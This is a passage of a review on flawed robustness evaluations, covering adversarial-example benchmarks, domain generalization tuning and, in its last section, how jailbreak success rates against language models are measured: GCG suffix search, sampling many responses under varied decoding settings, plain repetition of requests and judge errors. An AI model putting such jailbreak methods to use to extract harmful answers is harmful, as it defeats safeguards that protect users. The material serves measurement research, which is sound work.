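- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the colours. Gradient attacks fail on these, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
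- Models that make random choices while classifying. The same picture can get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition, and the randomness also disturbs the attacks.
- Models that solve an optimization problem for every picture. Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

These features often stop standard attacks without making a classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence could have one of these features. They prefer reliable figures for fewer defences, and say they will lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test. The three exclusions were still in the RobustBench documentation in May 2026.

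The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, so designers must publish a paper and also give them the trained network. The maintainers may temporarily list a designer's own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if the designer doesn't send the network.

A warning appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Athalye and colleagues listed this kind of result in 2018 as one sign of a faulty attack. The rule was prompted by the k-Winners-Take-All defense, against which Square Attack improved on the gradient attacks by more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the defense's accuracy fell from 18.5 to 7.4 percent.

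A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other valid attack has produced. The leaderboard ranks models by this column, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks. The ranking therefore combines a fixed test with tailored tests that can only lower a model's score.

Croce and colleagues also plan to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently does better with similar compute. Because they hold most of the networks, they could run the new attack on old entries too, so that old and new models are judged by the same test. *AUTO-ART*, a literature review (Talluri, 2026), cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The leaderboard still used AutoAttack in April 2026.

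### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 had 99 rows, including an ordinary network with 0 percent robust accuracy. The best model had 73.71 percent robust accuracy, compared with 66.56 percent for the best entry from 2021 and 44.04 percent for adversarial training from 2018. No entry had a publication date after 2024, so the table shows little about newer defences.

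Better training methods account for only part of this progress. The top model is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data and lists each network's architecture, but it fixes neither, so readers comparing methods have to find entries that match on both. Seven rows also depart slightly from the fixed budget, using 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

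In 16 of the 99 rows, the best known accuracy is lower than AutoAttack's figure. The difference is at most 0.13 points in 11 of them, but some of the larger differences change the ranking. The defence Stable Neural ODE would rank fifth by AutoAttack's figure of 71.28 percent, but ranks sixteenth by its best known accuracy of 64.20 percent.

Stable Neural ODE takes a network that is also on the leaderboard and adds a block that solves a differential equation. MeanSparse, another add-on, suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. The next table compares both with the networks they build on, including one from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100.

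| Add-on and data set | Network alone, AutoAttack (%) | With add-on, AutoAttack (%) | With add-on, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

With AutoAttack alone, every add-on seemed to raise the network's score, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under better attacks every network scored lower with its add-on than without it. For MeanSparse, the attackers used a smooth approximation of the added step when computing the gradient. For Stable Neural ODE, they created adversarial images using the underlying network and reused them against the full defense. All these scores are upper bounds on robustness, so the add-ons may not have done any harm, but the results no longer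 provide evidence that they helped.

The "best known" accuracy can differ from the AutoAttack accuracy only if someone tries another attack. In the other 83 rows, the two figures are equal, which could mean that other attacks failed to lower the accuracy or that nobody submitted one.

### Where AutoAttack fails

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier. They trained only this front end, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data, so it barely changed the images. It still masked the gradient severely, despite having none of the components that usually cause this. In the version published in 2025, they explain that they were looking for weaknesses in AutoAttack, not proposing a defence.

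Their most extreme result comes from an ensemble of three such models, which picks one at random for each classification or gradient computation. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the ensemble kept 90.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. For a stronger attack, Boytsov and colleagues altered pictures to fool the classifiers without their front ends, then showed these pictures to the full ensemble, whose accuracy fell to 18.2 percent.

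RobustBench's rules exclude this ensemble because it uses randomness, but anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on such a model. The package then prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests its version for randomized models. That version omits Square Attack, so it can't raise the flag that depends on that attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back and still got 90.8 percent.

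A single model with a front end is a fairer test of the leaderboard, because it appears to satisfy all three rules. It uses no randomness or optimization loop, and its gradient is usable, though misleading. Its accuracy was 92.4 percent under the gradient attacks, 41.0 percent after Square Attack and 15.2 percent after the tailored attack. RobustBench would have flagged the model, because Square Attack lowered accuracy by 51 points and the threshold is 0.2. But until someone submitted the tailored attack, the model's score would have been at least 25.8 points too high.

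Square Attack caused the difference between the results for the single model and the ensemble. It tries a change and keeps it if the loss rises, but with a random ensemble the loss can also rise because a different member was used. But randomness alone was not enough to make AutoAttack fail. Boytsov and colleagues also tested ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, and their accuracy under AutoAttack was 29 to 47 percent, slightly below the average for the members attacked separately.

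*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports a similar failure in a proposed defence. The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It also uses fresh randomness for each picture, so it too is outside the rules. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack had a 52 percent success rate, while a tailored attack had more than 85 percent.

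These rates include pictures that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Its clean accuracy was only 64.1 percent, so an attack that did nothing would have had a success rate of about 36 percent. Among the pictures the classifier got right without an attack, AutoAttack succeeded on about a quarter and the tailored attack on about four fifths, which is a wider gap than in the overall rates.

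| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Tailored attack (%) | Within RobustBench's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a front end, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 41.0 | 15.2 | Apparently, but with a warning flag |
| Random ensemble of three, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 | No |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 61.8 | 10.9 | No |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 64.1 | 47.9 | 13.6 | No |

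The tailored attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere used only known methods. Mainly, the attackers replaced the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions with a simple average, attacked that version, and reused the altered images on the original defence. They also averaged the gradient over up to 100 random runs. Even before these changes, an ordinary attack with 500 steps had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.0 percent, compared with 61.8 percent under AutoAttack.

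A quick check would have raised doubts about the original test. The researchers who retested the network replaced its final layer so that a small harmful change existed for every picture, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found this change in only 60 percent of cases, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

Tailored attacks can also make a model look less robust than it is. In the first version of this re-test, a programming error let changes reach ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's designers found the error. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the budget, so the re-testers now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program. Results in the "best known" column need the same care, because an invalid attack would unfairly lower a model's score.

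### The choice of budget

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that a budget of 8 out of 255 is unrealistically large. They argue that a real system could simply detect changes of this size and reject the picture. Their measure counts only attacks that get past a detector:

success under defence = share of attacks that fool the classifier × share that the detector misses

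Their detector looks for unusual frequency patterns in the picture or in the network's internal signals. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but the version of the detector using internal signals missed 0.33 percent of the altered pictures. It missed 41 and 47 percent of the pictures altered by two older attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. AutoAttack remained easy to detect when limited to smaller changes, and became easier to detect on larger images. Lorenz and colleagues therefore doubt that results on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures carry over to practical uses.

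Croce and colleagues instead justify the budget by arguing that its limits, taken from earlier research, should be too small to change the correct label. If a person can still see a cat in the altered picture, a classifier should too, whether or not a detector could notice the change. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in the real world.

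The detection results are weaker evidence against the budget than they look. AutoAttack was not optimized to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten detectors by attacking them directly. The two older attacks were hard to detect partly because a tiny perturbation is enough to fool an ordinary network. Fooling a robust network takes a larger perturbation, so the same attacks might be easier to detect there.

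Lorenz and colleagues' stronger point is that RobustBench measures accuracy at one budget on small images, so a model that ranks first there might not rank first at half the budget or on larger images. Fixing the budget makes models comparable, but 8/255 may not be the right value for a particular use.

### The same attack in different code

A protocol that names an attack but not the software still lets evaluators choose which implementation to use. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per picture and kept the best altered picture it found.

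To score an attack, they plot the network's accuracy against the size of the change and measure the area A under the curve. A stronger attack lowers accuracy sooner and leaves a smaller area. They then compare it with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest harmful change that any implementation found for each picture:

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A_best)

B is the area if accuracy never fell. If B is 9, the best attack leaves an area of 3, and the attack under test leaves 5, then the tested attack's optimality is (9 − 5)/(9 − 3) = 4/6, or 67 percent. This score covers a range of budgets rather than a single value such as 8/255.

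On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change across all pixels, APGD, the basis of two AutoAttack components, had an optimality of 90.9 percent in its original code but 26 percent in ART, a widely used library. ART restarted the attack five times by default, while the original code ran it once, so ART's version used up its passes before it could search for smaller changes. Part of the gap therefore comes from AttackBench's limit on passes and might shrink without it.

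The original code is not always the best choice either. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each colour value, the original APGD reached 39.1 percent and the version in the AdvLib library reached 97 percent. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default and the original used cross-entropy, which probably explains most of the difference. Two papers could both report testing a defence with APGD but have used attacks of very different strength.

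AutoAttack avoids this problem by using both losses, and RobustBench avoids differences in code by running one package on every model. AttackBench's results also support AutoAttack's choice of components. With limits on each colour value, the version of APGD that targets several wrong categories had the highest optimality on both data sets (97.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 percent on ImageNet). No single attack reached 100 percent, which is a reason to combine several.

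In the version published in 2025, Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add that users should check a library's attack before relying on it. These recommendations are in tension with using a fixed suite, because more varied attacks give a better estimate of each defence's robustness but make results harder to compare. RobustBench's two columns can accommodate results from both the fixed suite and more varied attacks.

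### Could AI agents do the tailored testing?

If tailored attacks became cheap, RobustBench could run one on every entry instead of waiting for outsiders to do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the code of a defence and asked for 1,000 altered images. An agent succeeded if the defence's accuracy on these images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. Testing each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the language model, and an agent took between 1 and 2⅓ days to test all 75 defences on a machine with one GPU.

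The agents did much better on clean, simple code. Of the 75 defences, 24 were implementations of this kind from a self-study course, and the best agent on them, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 (75 percent). The other 51 came from real research projects. The best agent on those used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 (21 percent), but it broke only 13 of the course defences.

Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps, which show where the Claude 3.7 agent got stuck on the 51 research implementations:

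| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

It failed on 20 defences before it could attack them, mostly because it could not convert complicated code into a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. These are mainly programming problems, which newer models probably handle better.

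Better programming alone would not fix some of the agent's failures. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent made one up (the sum of the pixel values), which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradient, the agent could take steps but did not recognize that they led in the wrong direction. Cheap agents could lower scores in the "best known" column, but an unchanged score would still be only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

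## DomainBed: choosing settings with sight of the test data

Most methods for making a classifier robust have settings that someone must choose. This is a particular problem in *domain generalization*, where developers train on data from several sources, called domains, and test on a domain the classifier has never seen. They might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. If they choose the settings by comparing scores on the sketches, the test domain is no longer unseen. In the public testbed DomainBed, 14 methods had the same search budget and the same selection rules, and no specialised method beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin.

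### How a useless method gains two points

Before training a network, developers choose *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the network). They also choose when to stop training. Normally they compare settings on a validation set of labelled examples that resemble the test data. In domain generalization they have no such examples, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that some researchers didn't report how they chose their settings, so readers couldn't rule out the use of test data.

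Suppose five runs of ordinary training, with different random starting points, get 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 percent on the test domain. A new method adds something that has no effect, so its five runs have the same spread of scores. Its designers try all five on the test domain and publish the best, 72 percent, next to the average of 70 for ordinary training. That run really is better on this domain, but a user without labelled examples from it can't tell which run it is, and will get 70 percent on average.

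If the results are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n runs averages

μ + σ × e(n)

where e(n) is 1.16 for five runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of 20 runs averages 73.7 percent. Giving every method 20 runs makes the comparison fair only if their results vary equally. A method with the same mean but twice the standard deviation would average 77.5.

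### What DomainBed fixes

In the published version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compare ordinary training with 13 specialised methods. Ordinary training, known in the field as empirical risk minimization or ERM, pools the training domains and minimizes the errors on all of them. The seven datasets are:

- **Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST:** handwritten digits with different colour patterns or rotations
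- **PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet:** objects in different styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches
- **VLCS:** photographs from four existing collections
- **Terra Incognita:** wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations

Each domain serves as the test domain in turn. For each one, every method gets 20 random combinations of settings, including those that all methods share, such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 58,000 networks. They then applied three selection rules to the same searches:

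- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on these examples. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a network without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and repeats this for each of them. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
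- **Test-domain validation**, or *oracle* selection, picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. DomainBed allows one look per combination, at the end of training, so that nobody can also pick the best stopping point.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark methods. Reporting its results shows how much access to the test domain helps.

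### The selection rule mattered more than the method

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets for ordinary training and six of the 13 specialised methods.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | Matches the statistics of internal features across domains | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
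| SagNet | Discourages reliance on style | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | Blends pictures from different domains | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| DANN | Hides from a second network which domain a picture came from | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| VREx | Penalizes unequal errors across domains | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | Seeks features that suit one classifier in all domains | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |

For ordinary training, switching from training-domain validation to the oracle raises accuracy by 2.1 points, while switching to leave-one-domain-out validation lowers it by 3.4. The best specialised method, CORAL, leads ordinary training by only 0.9 points under training-domain validation and 0.5 under the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation.

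These differences are large enough to reverse a paper's conclusion. Suppose a paper tuned each specialised method on the test domain but tuned ordinary training on the training domains. All 13 methods would then beat ordinary training, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. When every method uses training-domain validation, nine of the 13 do worse than ordinary training. VREx does worse than ordinary training under all three rules, but would appear to beat it by 1.6 points in the mismatched comparison.

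About 90 percent of the oracle's average benefit to ordinary training comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where it adds 6.3 and 6.9 points. On the other five datasets, it adds 0.3 points on average.

Colored MNIST shows why the rule can matter so much. In two of its domains, a digit's colour usually agrees with the label, while in the third it usually disagrees. The digit's shape is a weaker but more stable clue. When a model is trained on the first two domains, relying on colour also raises its validation score, so training-domain validation favours the wrong settings. Ordinary training then gets only 10 percent accuracy on the third domain.

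IRM was designed to ignore such misleading clues. With training-domain validation, it scores 52.0 percent on Colored MNIST, compared with 51.5 for ordinary training. With the oracle, it scores 67.7, compared with 57.8. A paper that compared IRM's oracle score with the ordinary score of 51.5 would report a gain of 16.2 points, but 6.3 of those would come from the selection rule alone. The remaining 9.9 points suggest that IRM can help, though some of them may come from greater variation between its runs. Either way, a user would need labelled examples from the test domain to find the right settings.

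Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ordinary training with the best published results on four of the datasets. Ordinary training was more accurate on three and averaged 81.9 percent, while the best published results averaged 81.6. The exception was PACS, where a method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8 percent. In DomainBed, RSC got 85.2 percent and ordinary training got 85.5. The comparison with published results is weaker evidence against the specialised methods, because some of the earlier papers used a smaller network. On the five datasets other than the digits, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 improved ordinary training by about five points, far more than any specialised method did.

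### What authors should disclose

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first recommend that designers specify a selection rule as part of their method. They reason that any such rule rests on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and that finding good assumptions is the main problem in this field, so a method without a rule is incomplete. They also ask researchers to label any result that relied on oracle selection and to state how they limited access to the test domain, because without a limit someone could train on it. They warn against comparing oracle results with baselines tuned without an oracle.

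These are requests, and readers mostly have to trust the authors' statements. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) states that it did not use target-domain data for training, validation, tuning or model selection. It also states that it chose the stopping point by the highest average accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.

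Papers should disclose the choice of stopping point separately because it offers so many options. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) examines 540 training runs, each with 51 saved versions of the network. The paper developed its selection rule on PACS and then applied it to two other datasets, but it acknowledges that the way the rule combines several measures was not fixed before those evaluations. It therefore calls the comparisons that depend on this combination exploratory.

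### Choices that remain open

A team can follow DomainBed's selection rule and still choose the range of settings to search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers could narrow this range after looking at test results and then run the official procedure within it. Researchers may also narrow it to save computation, since trying 20 combinations three times each means training 60 networks per test domain. For this reason, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) fixes the learning rate and leaves out two other settings, and *Moment Alignment* (2025) tries five combinations instead of 20. Nothing suggests that either paper used test results to narrow its search, but readers can't check whether it did.

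Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained network on several unseen domains, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. On two large datasets, oracle selection with a single test domain raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. Using three test domains reduced this gain by 35 to 79 percent.

Yu and colleagues also object to starting from a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, as DomainBed does. On Office-Home, training only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9 percent accuracy, while training the whole network gave 65.5. Since the extra training on Office-Home's domains lowered accuracy, the network's score came more from ImageNet than from generalization from those domains. On the sketches in PACS, which don't look much like ImageNet photographs, training the whole network raised accuracy by 31 points compared with training only the last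 layer. They recommend starting from a network trained without labels, or training from scratch.

The selection rule itself can also be fitted to the test data. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, avoided this by developing a rule on two datasets and freezing it before touching two others. The rule first keeps the 16 of 64 combinations that do best in training-domain validation. Among these, it picks the one with the highest

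average accuracy − standard deviation across domains

where each accuracy comes from a training domain left out in turn. The rule thus favours settings that work about equally well everywhere. On the 14 test domains of the two new datasets, it gained 0.097 points over plain training-domain validation, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It won on five domains and lost on nine. In individual domains the difference ranged up to a gain of 2.7 points and a loss of 4.3, so someone who developed and tested such a rule on a few favourable domains could easily have reported a success.

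### Objections to the comparison

Equal search budgets may be unfair to methods with more settings. Outside the digit datasets, ordinary training has four settings in DomainBed and DANN has about 13. If a combination worked well only when every setting fell in the better half of its range, 20 random tries would find a good combination 72 percent of the time with four settings, but only 0.24 percent of the time with 13. This example exaggerates the problem, since many settings hardly matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that more than 20 tries did not improve their results significantly. And it is reasonable for a benchmark to penalize a method that needs a much longer search, because that makes the method harder to use.

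The objection about the datasets is harder to answer. A method built for one kind of shift may look useless in an average over others. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain clearly changes how the picture relates to the label, which is the problem IRM was built for. It makes up one seventh of the average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that most of the datasets are realistic. They note that someone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. They also limit their negative finding to their own set-up. Many of the specialised methods can match ordinary training when the strength of their extra term is set close to zero, so a tie doesn't show that the extra term worked.

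*Moment Alignment* defends oracle selection, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least some data from the new domain. That is often true, and the paper also reports results with training-domain validation. But practitioners who have labelled examples from that domain could also use them to tune ordinary training, or add them to the training data. A fair test would give every method the same examples and include those alternatives.

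### The same fault in test-time adaptation

Methods that update a classifier during testing are also very sensitive to their settings. They learn from the classifier's own guesses, so one bad update can lead to worse guesses and further bad updates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten such methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. They used test labels to choose the settings, so their results are upper estimates of what a user could achieve.

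Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how methods perform without those labels. The table gives the accuracy of four methods, in percent, on ImageNet-C at severity 5, the usual level in this field. Without adaptation, the network's accuracy is 17.97%.

| How the settings were chosen | TENT | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
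| All test labels (oracle) | 31.37 | 35.98 | 33.29 | 25.01 |
| Labels for 100 test pictures | 30.29 | 32.25 | 31.81 | 23.59 |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures after adapting | 27.98 | 28.87 | 33.29 | 24.17 |
| Accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.08 | 14.60 | 31.81 | 23.93 |
| Most confident answers | 1.52 | 1.96 | 33.29 | 22.55 |

EATA, which adapts only to pictures scored as reliable and informative, is the best of the four with oracle selection. When settings are chosen by accuracy on ordinary pictures, it falls 4.4 points behind AdaContrast, and when they are chosen on another corrupted dataset, it does worse than no adaptation. The search also covered 16 combinations of settings for EATA but only eight for TENT. Cygert and colleagues warn that oracle selection can favour methods with more settings, which is the opposite of the objection to DomainBed. Both effects are possible, because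 a method with more settings has more chances of a lucky result if the search grows with them, but a fixed number of tries covers them more thinly.

Confidence is a poor guide for TENT and EATA because both already push the network towards confident answers. A network that confidently gives every picture the same label looks ideal by this measure. AdaContrast does well under all the rules in the table, but it trains on altered pictures, and some of the alterations resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Its stability also depends on the length of the test. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test data ten times, one rule that had matched the oracle for AdaContrast left it with 7.43 percent accuracy on another dataset.

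They recommend that every paper state its selection rule. Most papers that introduced such methods had listed only the final settings, and Cygert and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that had chosen settings without test labels. One, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), proposes choosing all settings on ImageNet-C's hold-out corruptions and then testing on different datasets. It also finds that very simple methods can match sophisticated ones when properly tuned.

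*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison of methods for adapting CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, found little progress among those that adapt to one picture at a time. On ten datasets of specialised categories, such as aircraft and flowers, one version of CLIP averaged 55.84 percent without adaptation and 57.80 percent with TPT, an early method. Six later methods of the same kind scored between 55.76 and 57.37 percent. Methods that also learn from earlier test pictures did better, scoring up to 59.38 percent. Sheng and colleagues gave every method the same starting model and text prompts, but took the other settings from the original implementations, and they call tuning during testing an open problem. Their comparison therefore removes many differences between the original experiments, but it doesn't remove any advantage a method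 gained if its designers used test labels to choose its settings.

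## Jailbreak success rates that count different things

An image classifier's answer is right if it matches the picture's label. A language model's answer to a harmful request has no such label, so researchers must decide which requests to test, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. They usually call the result an attack success rate whatever they decide, but Chouldechova and colleagues show that these rates often measure different things. In their main example, one jailbreak looks almost three times as effective as another, but it had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the other had one.

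### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Defining that probability takes a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests from which the test requests come, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can spend. Two rates are then comparable if they meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. The earlier medical example, which compares two-year with three-year survival, fails this condition.
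- **Measurement validity:** each rate must measure its own probability accurately. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones violates this condition.

Larger samples do not fix either problem, so a narrow confidence interval is no sign that a comparison is sound.

An attack success rate usually counts successfully attacked requests rather than successful attacks. When researchers try several attacks on the same request, they combine the results in different ways, sometimes under the same label. Chu and colleagues (2024) use "Top-1" for a rate that counts a request if any variant of a jailbreak works on it. In the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, another jailbreak, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best variant. If two variants each work on a different half of the requests, the rate is 100 percent under the first definition and 50 percent under the second. Tests of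 image classifiers that combine several attacks have the same ambiguity.

### One response against 392

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 0.89 for their jailbreak, generation exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They ran this search for 500 steps and judged one response to the request with the final string.

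Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model generates its answer. They sampled eight responses from each of 49 configurations, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this gives only a slightly lower success rate than judging every response. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeds.

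If a single response succeeds with probability p, K independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. As with false wins over many comparisons, therefore,

P(at least one success in K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If the model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01), then with K = 392 the probability that the request counts as a success is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98.

| Success probability of one response | 1 response | 50 responses | 392 responses |
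|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances too, by judging responses to 392 of the 500 versions it produces during its search. The published figures do not show which method would then have the higher success rate.

Counting a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when the attacker needs only one harmful answer and can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable a jailbreak is. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.9 and ten attempts, the first rule gives a success rate of almost 100 percent and the second gives 35 percent.

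Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the configurations themselves made Llama 2 13B Chat more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each configuration. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the output became more random.

This can happen because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 0.20 with either one response or 49. If every request instead succeeds with probability 0.2, the single-response rate is still 0.20, but the rate for 49 responses is almost 1. More random output moved many requests from a probability near zero to a slightly higher one, which barely changes the single-response rate but greatly raises the chance of at least one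 success in 49 tries. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate rose more clearly, so the configuration made some difference there even with one response per request.

The example also shows that a published average is not enough to calculate a many-attempt rate with the formula, because that rate also depends on how the probability varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own unknown probability and models these probabilities with a beta distribution.

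### Asking the same question 50 times

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. But they tried their baseline, the unaltered request, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried it 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, and measured a success rate of 0.83. The best published jailbreak had reached 0.88, with a margin of error of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. Repeating the unaltered request may therefore work about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most.

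The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They expected the two judges to agree on most responses but did not check. They also made the model's output very random, which can produce incoherent text that a judge may wrongly classify as a harmful answer.

In a similar experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unaltered requests and measured a success rate of 100 percent with a check that only looked for refusal phrases. A stricter judge gave 50 percent, and an informal reading of the answers gave about 42 percent. By that reading, repetition worked on some requests, but more than half of the successes the check counted were false. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a jailbreak and counts a request as a success if any attempt works should show that the jailbreak beats plain repetition.

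### How a judge's errors create a difference

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

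measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's responses:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recognised, out of 50 | 45 (TPR 0.90) | 38 (TPR 0.76) |
| Failures counted as successes, out of 50 | 15 (FPR 0.30) | 8 (FPR 0.16) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

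System A looks 14 points more vulnerable, although the true rates and the judge's accuracy are the same. Readers could not notice this if a paper reported only the judge's overall accuracy.

Researchers who know both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for B. But estimating the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) requires human labels for a sample of each system's responses, and the correction becomes unreliable when the two rates are close together.

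Such differences also occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge reversed the order, with 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

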